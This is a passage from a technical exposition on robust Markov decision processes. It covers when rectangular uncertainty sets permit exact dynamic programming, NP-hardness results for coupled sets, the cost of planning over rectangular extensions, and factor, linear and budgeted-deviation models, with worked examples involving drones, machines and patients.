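No kernel in the set gives a lower return. Because the columns sum to one, the process spends equal time in the long run in every state it can reach from $s_0$. The time $\tau$ between visits to $s_0$ therefore averages to the number of those states, which is at most $n$. Since $\gamma^\tau$ is convex in $\tau$, Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\ge\gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}\ge\gamma^n$, so $R\ge1/(1-\gamma^n)$.

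It remains to show that if some kernel reaches this bound, the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. A kernel reaches the bound only if $\tau$ always equals $n$. The kernel may still be random, but it is doubly stochastic, so by Birkhoff's theorem it is a weighted average of permutations, each with positive weight. These permutations use only links in the graph, because the kernel gives every other move probability zero. If one of them returned to $s_0$ in fewer than $n$ steps, the kernel would follow the same path with positive probability, and $\tau$ would sometimes be less than $n$. Each permutation therefore takes $n$ steps to return to $s_0$ and visits every point on the way, so it is a Hamiltonian cycle.

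An algorithm that could decide whether the robust return is at most $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ would therefore decide whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. For example, a graph of four points in a row, with two-way links between neighbours, has no Hamiltonian cycle. With $s_0$ at one end and $\gamma=0.8$, the threshold is 1.69. The column condition forces the first two points to swap with each other and the last two to do the same, so the process is back at $s_0$ every second step and the robust return is 2.78. Adding a two-way link between the ends creates a Hamiltonian cycle, and the robust return falls to 1.69. If the column condition is instead dropped on the original graph, the adversary can choose each state's row separately. It then sends the process to the far end and keeps it moving between the last two points, for a return of 1. The adversary now faces an ordinary MDP, which a computer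 can solve quickly.

Evaluation can be hard even when the coupling is simple. In the betting example, all states share one next-state distribution, and Grand-Clément proves that sets of this form are NP-hard to evaluate when there are many states. The proof is a reduction from the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Moving between two linked points gives no reward, and any other move, including staying put, gives a reward of 1. The adversary does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest such group. A reward then comes only when the same point is drawn twice in a row, which has probability $1/k$ for a group of $k$ points. With a discount factor of one half and a separate starting state that gives no reward, the robust return is $1/k$.

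Neither construction gives the agent a choice of action, so the difficulty lies entirely in the adversary's problem. The return depends on the kernel in much the same way as on the policy, yet finding the best policy for a known kernel is easy. Grand-Clément traces the difference to the sets the two players choose from. The set of policies is always a product over states, because the agent's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another, but an uncertainty set need not be a product.

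### Exactness for all rewards requires rectangularity

Rectangularity is sufficient for dynamic programming, the state-by-state recursion, to give the right answer. In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) call an uncertainty set tractable if dynamic programming correctly evaluates every stationary policy for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. They prove that a compact convex set is tractable only if it is rectangular.

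Grand-Clément extends this result from evaluating policies to finding the best one. For a compact set $\mathcal{P}$, let $\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{P})$ be its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of kernels in $\mathcal{P}$. Solving the robust Bellman equation gives the best robust return over $\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{P})$ for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if $\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{P})$ is s-rectangular.

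Both proofs rely on the simultaneous solvability property. Suppose that a table $U$ assigns a number to every combination of state, action and next state, and that the adversary wants to minimise the expected number in each state, adding up over the actions. The property holds if, for every such table, one kernel in the set achieves the minimum in all states at once:

$$\bigcap_{s}\ \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s,a,s')\ \neq\ \emptyset\quad\text{for every }U.$$

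The examples above all violate it. In the bearing example, the adversary's best choice is the light bearing in the working state but the heavy one in the broken state.

A simple case shows why exact evaluation requires this property. Suppose the discount factor is zero, the rewards are $U$, every starting state is equally likely, and the policy takes every action with equal probability. The true robust return is the minimum, over kernels, of an average across states, but the recursion computes the average of each state's minimum. The two are equal only if a single kernel attains all of these minima. For the result about optimal policies, Grand-Clément first adjusts the rewards so that this evenly mixed policy is optimal, and then the same argument applies.

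The property in turn forces the convex hull to be rectangular, as a plot of the two bearings shows. With breakdown probability on the horizontal axis and repair probability on the vertical axis, the light bearing is at $(0.4,0.5)$ and the heavy one at $(0.1,0.1)$. Their convex hull is the line segment between them, and its rectangular extension is the rectangle with these points as opposite corners. The corner at $(0.4,0.1)$ lies off the segment, so a straight line can separate the two. That line corresponds to a table $U$ for which the corner gives a lower value than every point on the segment. Minimising state by state picks the corner, which is not in the set, so the property fails. The same argument works in any number of dimensions whenever the hull leaves out some part of its rectangular extension.

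The theorem refers to the convex hull because some kernels never affect these minimisations. Suppose there are two states and one action, and the probability of moving to the first state from each state is either 0 or 1, in any combination. The four possible kernels are the corners of a square and form an s-rectangular set. Adding a fifth kernel with both probabilities equal to one half makes the set non-rectangular, because combining its row for one state with a corner kernel's row for the other gives a kernel outside the set. But the new kernel is at the centre of the square and is never the only minimiser, so the property still holds and the hull is still the full square.

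A matching theorem shows that the recursion that takes a separate minimum for every state-action pair is exact for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if the convex hull of the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

The earlier example has no uniformly optimal policy, which is typical of uncertainty sets that couple states. Grand-Clément proves that, with at least two states and two actions, a compact convex uncertainty set has a uniformly optimal policy for every choice of rewards and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular. The result also covers policies with memory. So for every compact convex set that couples states, the best policy depends on the starting distribution for some choice of rewards and discount factor. If the uniformly optimal policy must also be deterministic, the set's convex hull has to be sa-rectangular.

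### What the theorems leave open

The theorems require the recursion to work for all rewards, but an engineer usually has one reward function. With a coupled set, the recursion may fail for some rewards and still work for that one. The proofs of necessity also use a discount factor of zero and rewards that depend on the next state, so they do not show how large the error will be in a long task with ordinary rewards.

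Grand-Clément and colleagues study one restricted class in detail, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. In an ordinary MDP this restriction costs nothing, since a planner can replace a reward that depends on the next state with its expected value. In a robust MDP, that expected value depends on the unknown kernel. With the restriction in place, the recursion evaluates every stationary policy correctly if and only if a weaker form of simultaneous solvability holds:

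$$\bigcap_{s}\ \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\ \neq\ \emptyset\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ and }V.$$

The same values $V$ now rank the possible next states from every current state, which removes many of the conflicts between states. If the rewards in the betting example did not depend on the next state, the adversary's best choice in both states would be to move probability towards the less valuable next state, and one shared $p$ could do that. Several other kinds of coupled set also pass this test, including the r-rectangular sets discussed later, in which states share underlying factors.

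For any set that passes, however, every stationary policy has the same robust return as it does over the rectangular extension, so the coupling does not improve the guarantee. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that this "severely undermines" the usefulness of the existing non-rectangular models. That criticism is fair, but only for sets that pass the test. The machine's rewards depend only on its state and the agent's action, and from either state, ending up broken is worse than ending up working. But neither bearing combines frequent breakdowns with slow repairs, so the set fails even the weaker test, and the coupling does improve the guarantee.

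The theorems also concern only one method, because "tractable" here means solvable by a recursion over the original states, which is narrower than its usual meaning in computer science. The two bearings are intractable in this sense, but we can easily evaluate a policy for them by computing its ordinary return with each bearing and taking the lower one. The same approach works for any short list of kernels. In slides for a talk with the same title as their paper, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) list gradient-based methods, which would search for the worst kernel in small steps, as a possible way to go beyond dynamic programming.

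## What is lost by treating coupled errors as independent

A planner who faces a coupled uncertainty set can still use the fast methods for rectangular sets by planning for its rectangular extension. The resulting guarantee is valid, but it may be far below the true robust return, and a planner who relies on it may choose a worse policy.

### A valid bound that leads to a bad choice

Suppose a drone must fly to an oil platform, pick up a sample and fly back along the same line. A steady wind that slows it on one leg helps it on the other. Let $t$ describe the wind, from 0 for a strong headwind on the way out to 1 for a strong tailwind. The drone completes the outward leg with probability $0.5+0.4t$ and the return leg with probability $0.9-0.4t$. The planner knows only that $t$ lies between 0 and 1. The sample is worth 1 if both legs succeed and nothing otherwise, and the trip is short enough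 to ignore discounting. The expected return is

$$(0.5+0.4t)(0.9-0.4t)=0.45+0.16\,t(1-t).$$

This is lowest when the wind is strongest in either direction, so the robust return is 0.45.

The robust Bellman equation minimizes over the wind separately for each leg. At the platform, the worst wind for the return leg, $t=1$, gives a value of 0.5. At the start, the worst wind for the outward leg, $t=0$, multiplies this by another 0.5, giving 0.25. No steady wind is a headwind in both directions, so 0.25 comes from a kernel outside the set.

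Suppose a boat could fetch the sample instead, but so late that the sample would be worth only 0.35. A planner who uses the rectangular extension compares 0.35 with 0.25 and sends the boat, although the drone guarantees 0.45. Any certain alternative worth between 0.25 and 0.45 leads to the same mistake. The bound also gets relatively looser as the task gets longer. If the drone has to make three round trips in the same wind, the true worst case is $0.45^3$, or 0.091, while the extension gives $0.25^3$, or 0.016.

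In general, let $\bar\pi$ be the best policy for the extension. Then

$$\min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal{P})}R(\bar\pi,P)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\bar\pi,P)\ \le\ \max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P).$$

The left term is the guarantee the planner computes, the middle term is the guarantee the chosen policy actually has, and the right term is the best guarantee available. For the boat they are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.45. The planner can close a gap between the first two by re-evaluating the finished policy over the coupled set, where that is feasible. A gap between the last two is guaranteed return lost by choosing the wrong policy, and re-evaluating that policy does not recover it.

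### Shrinking the set can make the guarantee false

A designer who finds the rectangular answer too pessimistic might shrink each interval. In the drone example, cutting both probability intervals from $[0.5,0.9]$ to $[0.6,0.8]$ raises the computed worst case to $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. This is still below the true worst case of 0.45, so the guarantee remains valid, and the planner now correctly chooses the drone over the boat.

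Shrinking the intervals can also do harm. Suppose the unknown is haze instead of wind, with $t=0$ for the thickest haze and $t=1$ for clear air. Haze hinders both legs equally, so both probabilities are $0.5+0.4t$, and the true worst case is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The rectangular extension is the same square as before, but its worst corner is now in the coupled set, so the extension gives the exact worst case. A designer who shrinks the intervals as before computes 0.36 and sends the drone, although in the thickest haze its expected return is 0.10 below what the boat guarantees.

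| Unknown condition | True worst case | Rectangular extension | Intervals cut to $[0.6,0.8]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, which helps one leg and hinders the other | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Haze, which hinders both legs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The intervals are identical in the two rows, so the designer cannot tell from them whether shrinking is safe. That depends on how the errors vary together, which the rectangular extension discards. A safer way to reduce conservatism is to restrict $t$ itself, which requires the designer to defend a claim about the weather instead of an arbitrary cut. If measurements show that $t$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the true worst cases become 0.48 for wind and 0.36 for haze.

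People often justify smaller sets on the grounds that everything rarely goes wrong at once. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) make this case against rectangular sets in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, since such sets in effect assume that all the parameters take their worst values simultaneously. They propose limiting how many parameters may deviate. Their argument relies on the errors in different states being weakly correlated or statistically independent. Rectangularity is a different kind of independence, which allows every combination of errors without specifying how likely each one is.

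Suppose that $t$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If the haze on each leg were independent, the expected return would have a 13 per cent chance of falling below the designer's 0.36. With the same haze on both legs, the chance is 25 per cent, because any $t$ below 0.25 is enough. With wind, the expected return never falls below 0.36.

### Why volume does not measure lost return

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue that rectangular extensions are far too large. Their main example of a coupled set is a ball, which caps the sum of squared errors across all the probabilities in the kernel. The sa-rectangular extension applies the same cap to each row separately. They prove that the ball's share of this extension's volume shrinks exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, and that its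 share of the s-rectangular extension's volume shrinks exponentially with the number of states.

If each state-action pair has only two possible next states, each row of the transition kernel has one free parameter, and the rectangular extension is the cube that encloses the ball. The ball fills 79 per cent of the cube in two dimensions, 52 per cent in three, 0.25 per cent in ten and about one part in 40 million in twenty. In high dimensions, most of the cube's volume lies outside the ball, towards the corners, where every row has a large error at the same time. Kumar and colleagues consider such kernels very unlikely and conclude that rectangular robust MDPs are overly conservative.

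There is also a statistical reason to prefer rounded sets. For large samples, the smallest possible confidence sets around the maximum-likelihood estimate of a kernel are non-rectangular ellipsoids (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023, *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*).

The robust return depends on the worst kernel in the set, not on the set's volume. In both drone examples, the coupled set is a line segment with zero area inside a square, but extending it to the full square understates the guarantee by 0.20 for wind and by nothing for haze.

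Larger problems can behave like the haze example. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, describe a set in which two states share a single unknown next-state distribution $w$. The set's rectangular extension lets the two distributions differ, which adds dimensions, so the original set has zero volume within the extension. But if rewards do not depend on the next state, the original set passes the weaker solvability test described earlier, so the extension does not lower a stationary policy's worst-case return.

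Even with a ball, the loss of return grows much more slowly than the volume. Suppose the errors are small enough for their effects to add up, and that $n$ rows matter equally, so that an error of size $x$ in any of them lowers the return by $gx$. In the cube, the adversary sets every error to its maximum $r$ and lowers the return by $ngr$. In the ball, the errors must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2\le r^2,$$

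so the adversary does best by setting each one to $r/\sqrt n$, which lowers the return by $\sqrt n\,gr$. The extension therefore overstates the damage by a factor of $\sqrt n$. With twenty rows that is about 4.5, although the volumes differ by a factor of 40 million. If the policy depends on only one of the uncertain rows, the adversary can put the whole error there in either set, and the extension costs nothing.

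The earlier example of a machine that runs at twenty temperatures fits this pattern. Always running fast returns 50 in the nominal model and is guaranteed to return at least 46.7 over the joint confidence region. That region allows a breakdown probability of 0.340 at any single temperature, but its extension allows 0.340 at all twenty at once. The guarantee then falls to 35.7, and the shortfall from the nominal return grows from 3.3 to 14.3. A planner who used the extension would therefore run the machine slowly, for a return of 40.

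However, a planner can calibrate a smaller rectangular set directly from the data instead of extending the joint region. The corrected separate regions form such a set, also with 95 per cent confidence, and they guarantee 42.0, which is enough to justify running fast. Comparing a ball with its own extension therefore exaggerates how much rectangularity lowers the guarantee when the set comes from data.

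### Measured effects on nominal and worst-case return

Planning against impossible kernels can lower both the return in ordinary conditions and the guaranteed return, although people often describe conservatism as giving up some of the first to raise the second. In the temperature example, the planner who uses the extension of the joint region runs slowly and gets 40 in the nominal model instead of 50. The guaranteed return over the joint region is also 40, instead of 46.7.

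Goyal and Grand-Clement report a similar pattern in two numerical examples. They used a factor model, in which every next-state distribution is a known mixture of a few underlying distributions, and only those underlying distributions are uncertain. The robust policy for this coupled set had better worst-case and nominal returns than the robust policy for an s-rectangular set, and it also performed better empirically. They conclude that the factor model is less conservative.

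The coupling itself probably did not produce the improvement. The rewards in their model depend only on the current state and action, and the underlying distributions vary independently. Grand-Clément shows that when these conditions hold, every stationary policy has the same robust return with the factor set as with its rectangular extension. The gain therefore probably came from differences in size and shape between the factor set and the rectangular set they chose. If so, a better-calibrated rectangular set might have done as well.

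The other evidence is less direct. Li and colleagues warn that a policy computed for the rectangular extension may perform poorly in out-of-sample tests, citing 2013 experiments by Wiesemann and colleagues. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues compare their dual method for evaluating policies over a ball with other search methods on speed and accuracy, but they do not test whether planning for the ball yields better policies than planning for its extension.

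### Environments that change while the agent acts

The best defence of rectangularity is that the transition kernel may change during a run. If the wind can reverse while the drone is at the platform, it may blow against the drone on both legs. The worst case is then 0.25, the value given by the rectangular extension, and a planner who relies on 0.45 is overconfident.

Grand-Clément analyses adversaries that can choose a new kernel from the same set at every step, and classifies them by what they observe before choosing. The table applies the results to the machine with two possible bearings, assuming that it starts in working order and the agent always runs it fast. With the light bearing, the machine breaks down often but can be repaired quickly. The heavy bearing makes breakdowns rarer and repairs slower.

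| When the adversary chooses | Worst return of a stationary policy | Return in the bearing example |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the run | Robust return over the set itself | 39.1 |
| At every step, before seeing the current state | No higher than for a fixed kernel and no lower than over the s-rectangular extension | 33.5 |
| At every step, after seeing the state but not the action | Robust return over the s-rectangular extension | 28.0 |
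| At every step, after seeing the state and the action | Robust return over the sa-rectangular extension | 28.0 |

The last two figures are equal because this policy always takes the same action. To reach 28.0, the adversary has to match the bearing to the machine's current state. An adversary that cannot see that state must guess, but it can calculate the probability that the machine is working from the previous state and the bearing it used. It does best by fitting the light bearing when that probability is at least 0.9 and the heavy bearing when it is at most 0.6, and no values in between arise. Some of its guesses are wrong, so the return is higher, at 33.5. This adversary's problem resembles a partially observable MDP, in which a decision maker acts on beliefs about a hidden state.

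The worst-case return can differ greatly between a fixed and a changing kernel. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process with two states earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The probability $p$ of moving to the first state is the same in both states. If the adversary must fix $p$ for the whole run, the return is at least 4.99 with a discount factor of 0.9. If it can change $p$ at every step, it can make the process switch states every time, and the return is zero. It doesn't need to observe the current state to do this, because every move is certain and it can keep track of the state itself.

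For a stationary policy, a fixed adversary and one that sees the state at every step give the same value exactly when the coupled set contains a kernel that is worst over the whole s-rectangular extension. An adversary that chooses before seeing the state then gives that value too, because its value lies between the other two. The three values always agree when the set is s-rectangular, and if the set is sa-rectangular, seeing the action makes no difference either. They can also agree by coincidence, as in the haze example, where the thickest haze is worst for both legs. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, if rewards do not depend on the next state, the values agree for every stationary policy when the set passes their weaker test, as the factor sets above do.

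Even when stationary policies have equal values, the best policies may not, because a policy with memory can exploit a kernel that stays fixed. With the two fast settings described earlier, only one of which is safe, switching after the first breakdown guarantees 50.8 if the safe setting stays the same. If the adversary can swap the settings at every step before the agent acts, the agent learns nothing useful from past breakdowns, and the best guarantee is 42.9, from choosing a setting by coin toss at each step. If the adversary sees the agent's action first, it can make the chosen setting dangerous every time, and the best guarantee is 40, from running slowly.

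Grand-Clément proves that some stationary policy is always optimal against an adversary who sees the current state. The planner can therefore use the standard rectangular methods, which makes this problem easier than the original one with a fixed kernel. The best policy may have to change over time if the adversary must choose before seeing the state. In a four-state example, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.30, while a policy that uses different probabilities after the first step guarantees 0.3125.

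Planning for a changing kernel also gives some protection against omitted dynamics. If a simulator leaves out the battery's condition, no single kernel is correct, so a guarantee for a fixed kernel does not apply. The rectangular guarantee still holds as long as the next-state distributions at each step stay within the set for that state, because an adversary that can react to the whole history can reproduce the effect of the battery's condition.

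The choice of adversary should therefore depend on the source of the error. A robot's unknown mass or a mistake in estimating a constant transition probability stays the same throughout a run, so the rectangular extension guards against changes that cannot happen. Gusting wind and the behaviour of other people can change from step to step, and independent choices may describe them well. Much real change lies between these extremes. Joints that wear over months barely change during a single task, and a wind that can reverse usually does not do so at the worst moment on every trip. In such cases, assuming a fixed kernel overestimates the worst-case return, while the rectangular extension underestimates it.

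## Restricted forms of coupling between states

Several models fall between rectangular uncertainty sets and fully general ones by allowing only certain kinds of coupling between states. Factor models let many states share a few uncertain components, and budget models limit how often the environment may depart from the nominal kernel. Dynamic programming works for factor models only with some reward functions, and in those cases the models give the same guarantees as rectangular sets. Budget models can give better guarantees if the agent can tell when a departure has occurred.

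### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement motivate the factor model with an example from medicine. The states are a patient's possible health conditions, the actions are treatments, and the kernel describes how the disease progresses. Genetics, demographics and physiology influence this progression in every condition, so if the estimate for one condition is wrong, the estimates for the others are probably wrong in related ways. The model represents these shared influences by $r$ distributions over next states, called factors, and makes every row of the kernel a mixture of them:

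$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i,\qquad w^i\in\mathcal{W}^i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, non-negative and sum to one. The factors are uncertain, and the adversary chooses each $w^i$ independently from its own set $\mathcal{W}^i$. A set of this form is r-rectangular. It couples states because changing one factor changes every row where it has positive weight. Every sa-rectangular set is also r-rectangular, with one factor for each state-action pair. Independence is an important restriction because without it any uncertainty set could take this form, including those that are NP-hard to evaluate.

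Suppose a patient's next condition is well, ill or dead, with discounted future values of 10, 6 and 0. Under the first factor, which applies when treatment works, the patient recovers with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and otherwise stays ill. Under the second, which applies when treatment fails, the patient dies with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 and otherwise stays ill. A low dose works half the time and gives an immediate reward of 2. A high dose works 80 per cent of the time, but its immediate reward is only 1 because it is more invasive.

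The algorithm first finds the lowest expected value of each factor. This is $0.6\times10+0.4\times6=8.4$ when treatment works and $0.6\times6=3.6$ when it fails. It then combines these two numbers using each action's weights. The low dose is worth $2+0.5\times8.4+0.5\times3.6=8.0$, and the high dose is worth $1+0.8\times8.4+0.2\times3.6=8.44$, so the doctor should prescribe the high dose. For a patient in another condition the weights change, but the numbers 8.4 and 3.6 stay the same. In general, one pass computes

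$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}^i}\sum_{s'}w(s')v(s')\Big],$$

and repeated passes converge as in ordinary value iteration. Each pass solves $r$ worst-case problems instead of one for every state-action pair. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that the total running time is polynomial and that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Goh and colleagues had already used a factor model to compare the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer, but their method could only evaluate a given policy.

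### What the experiments compared

The two numerical examples from Goyal and Grand-Clement mentioned earlier are small. In the first, a machine wears out over eight states, and the agent decides when to send it to one of two repair states. In the second, a doctor chooses between no drug, a low dose and a high dose for a patient who is in one of five conditions or dead. They approximated the nominal kernels by mixtures of 12 factors for the machine and 8 for the patient, and allowed each probability in a factor to be wrong by up to 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09. For comparison, they built an s-rectangular set with the same limit on each probability.

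The table gives their results for the largest error. They scaled returns so that the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 in the nominal model. The last column is an average over 10,000 random kernels in which every probability is within 0.09 of its nominal value. Dashes mark figures they do not report.

| Problem and policy | Nominal return | Worst case, factor set | Worst case, s-rectangular set | Average over random kernels |
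|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: ordinary policy, also the robust policy for the factor set | 100 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 97.6 |
| Machine: robust policy for the s-rectangular set | 97.8 | – | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| Patient: ordinary policy | 100 | 35.6 | 31.5 | – |
| Patient: robust policy for the factor set | 92.9 | 36.6 | – | 73.8 |
| Patient: robust policy for the s-rectangular set | 89.6 | – | 38.7 | 64.9 |

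In both problems, the policy for the factor set did better in the nominal model and on average, but its reported advantage in the worst case is doubtful. Each policy's worst case is over a different set, and in the patient problem the s-rectangular policy has the higher worst-case figure. In the machine problem, planning for the factor set did not change the policy, so the advantage there came from taking no precautions against model error.

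The s-rectangular set also allowed the adversary larger total errors. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a maximum error of $\tau$ per probability, the absolute errors in one factor could add up to at most $\sqrt{S}\,\tau$. The same limit applies to every row, since a row is a mixture of factors. In the s-rectangular set, the limit was $\sqrt{SA}\,\tau$ for all the actions in a state together. If a policy always takes the same action in a state, the adversary can put all of that error on that action. This is 1.4 times the factor set's limit in the machine problem and 1.7 times in the patient problem. Apart from small errors in fitting the factors, the s-rectangular set therefore contains every row that the factor set allows for that action. Such a policy was bound to have a lower worst case under the s-rectangular set, whether or not sharing factors is useful.

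### Why factor sets are equivalent to rectangular ones

In the treatment example, the first factor is worst when the recovery probability is 0.6, whatever the patient's condition and dose. An adversary who could pick a different recovery probability for every condition and dose would pick 0.6 each time, so the extra freedom would be worthless. The same holds for any r-rectangular set if the reward does not depend on the next state. For any values $V$ of the next states,

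$$\min_{w^1,\dots,w^r}\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\sum_{s'}w^i(s')V(s')=\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}^i}\sum_{s'}w(s')V(s'),$$

and the factors that achieve the minimum on the right are the same for every state and action. Grand-Clément uses this to prove the equivalence mentioned earlier, that every stationary policy has the same robust return over a compact r-rectangular set as over its sa-rectangular extension. The two sets also have the same best robust return.

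A second proof splits each step in two. The process first moves from its current state to a factor $i$ with known probability $u_{sa}(i)$, then from that factor to the next state according to the distribution $w^i$. This gives a larger MDP in which the factors are extra states where the agent has no choice of action, and each half-step is discounted by $\sqrt\gamma$. The only uncertain transition probabilities in this MDP are the distributions $w^i$, which vary independently, so its uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

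Rewards that depend on the next state undermine both proofs. If staying ill has a higher reward than recovering in one condition but a lower reward in another, the worst recovery probability differs between the two conditions, and a shared factor can take only one value. In the larger MDP, an extra state does not record where the process came from, so it no longer determines the reward. The betting problem and the construction based on the clique problem, both from earlier sections, are r-rectangular with $r=1$, because in each of them all states share one next-state distribution. In the betting problem, a policy with memory beats every stationary policy, and in the clique construction, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard.

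In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a revision of the paper that criticised such models, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) accept that these models are useful for describing uncertainty. For example, the factor model may help a planner choose a good uncertainty set. Data from every state bear on the same few factors, so the planner may be able to estimate them more precisely than each row separately. That would give a smaller set and a better guarantee, but the planner could then switch to the rectangular extension without losing anything.

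Grand-Clément describes a looser version in which the adversary also picks the weights, separately for every state-action pair. This version is also equivalent to its sa-rectangular extension when rewards do not depend on the next state, and Grand-Clément suggests that using rectangular sets directly may be easier. The equivalence does not cover the machine with two possible bearings, because separate factors for breakdowns and repairs would not be independent.

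### Linear models for large state spaces

Researchers in reinforcement learning use almost the same structure under another name. In a linear MDP, $d$ known features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ describe each state-action pair, and both the reward and the next-state distribution are linear in these features. The d-rectangular version, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses features that are non-negative and sum to one. Each component of the nominal kernel has its own uncertainty ball of radius $\rho$:

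$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i,\qquad \mu_i\in\mathcal{U}_\rho(\mu_i^0).$$

The linear model is the factor model with $r=d$ and the features as weights, usually over a fixed number of steps with a separate kernel for each step. Goyal and Grand-Clement used the factor model to represent coupled errors, whereas the linear model is meant for problems with too many states to store a value for each one.

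A common remedy for such problems is to approximate the values by a linear function of the features. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts Ma and colleagues' warning that this can lead to poor decisions in robust MDPs, because taking a worst case is not a linear operation. With a d-rectangular set, no approximation is necessary. If the reward is $\sum_i\phi_i(s,a)\theta_i$ and $V$ is the robust value function at the next step, the robust value of an action is exactly

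$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\Big[\theta_i+\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{U}_\rho(\mu_i^0)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')V(s')\Big].$$

An agent therefore needs only $d$ numbers per time step, however many states there are. *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the model's computational efficiency to this separation of the worst-case problem into $d$ parts. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) relies on a robust Bellman equation that Liu and Xu proved for these sets in 2024.

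*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes d-rectangular sets as less conservative than sa-rectangular ones in certain cases. This can be true when the sa-rectangular set is built from a separate ball around every row. With total variation or KL balls of the same radius, such a set contains every row that the d-rectangular set allows, and usually others as well. However, a d-rectangular set cannot be less conservative than its own sa-rectangular extension, because rewards in a linear MDP do not depend on the next state.

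### A budget of deviations

In Mannor and colleagues' "lightning does not strike twice" model, each state has nominal parameters and its own set of possible deviations, but at most $D$ states may deviate. The model is an ordinary MDP when $D$ is zero and s-rectangular when $D$ equals the number of states. Mannor and colleagues give a formula for choosing $D$ when states deviate independently. For example, if each of 100 states deviates with probability 0.02, the formula gives at least 95 per cent confidence that at most six deviate.

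If the adversary fixes the deviations before the run and the agent cannot observe them, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy guarantees a given return, even if each state's parameters can vary only along a line segment. When only the rewards are uncertain, a planner can find the best randomised policy in polynomial time. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) proves that requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard again, even with two stages and a single reward that may deviate.

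Mannor and colleagues also propose an adaptive version that is much easier to solve. It counts the steps at which the parameters deviate, instead of the states. At each step, the adversary sees the state and the agent's action, and then either keeps the nominal parameters or uses up one deviation. The agent learns afterwards which it did. Past deviations affect the future only through the number $d$ that remain, so adding $d$ to the state is enough to restore dynamic programming. With nominal kernel $\hat P$, nominal reward $\hat r$ and a set $\mathcal{U}_s$ of possible parameters in state $s$, the value at step $t$ is

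$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\min\Big\{\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)v_{t+1}(s',d),\ \min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)v_{t+1}(s',d-1)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first expression in the braces applies if the adversary does not use a deviation, and the second applies if it does. When $d=0$, only the first remains. The planner works backwards from the last step, and computing time grows in proportion to $D$.

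Suppose the drone that fetches a sample from an oil platform may meet one gust per trip, but no more. On each leg it can fly directly or take a longer, sheltered route, with these probabilities of success:

| Leg | Direct, no gust | Direct, with gust | Sheltered, with or without gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Return | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

As before, the sample is worth 1 only if both legs succeed. At the platform, a drone that has already met the gust should fly back directly, which is worth 0.9. If the gust may still come, the direct route guarantees only 0.4, so the drone should take the sheltered route, which is worth 0.7.

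On the outward leg, flying directly gives $0.9\times0.7=0.63$ if the adversary saves the gust and $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ if the adversary uses it at once, so the direct route guarantees 0.54. The sheltered route guarantees $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. The drone should therefore fly out directly, then return directly if it met the gust and by the sheltered route if it did not. A rectangular set would allow a gust on both legs, and the best policy would then be to take the sheltered route both ways, which guarantees 0.49.

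### Can the agent observe deviations?

The improvement from 0.49 to 0.54 depends on whether the drone knows if it has already met the gust. If it cannot tell, flying out directly guarantees at most 0.485, even if the drone chooses its return route at random with the best possible probabilities. Taking the sheltered route both ways is then the best policy, and knowing there will be at most one gust does not improve the guarantee.

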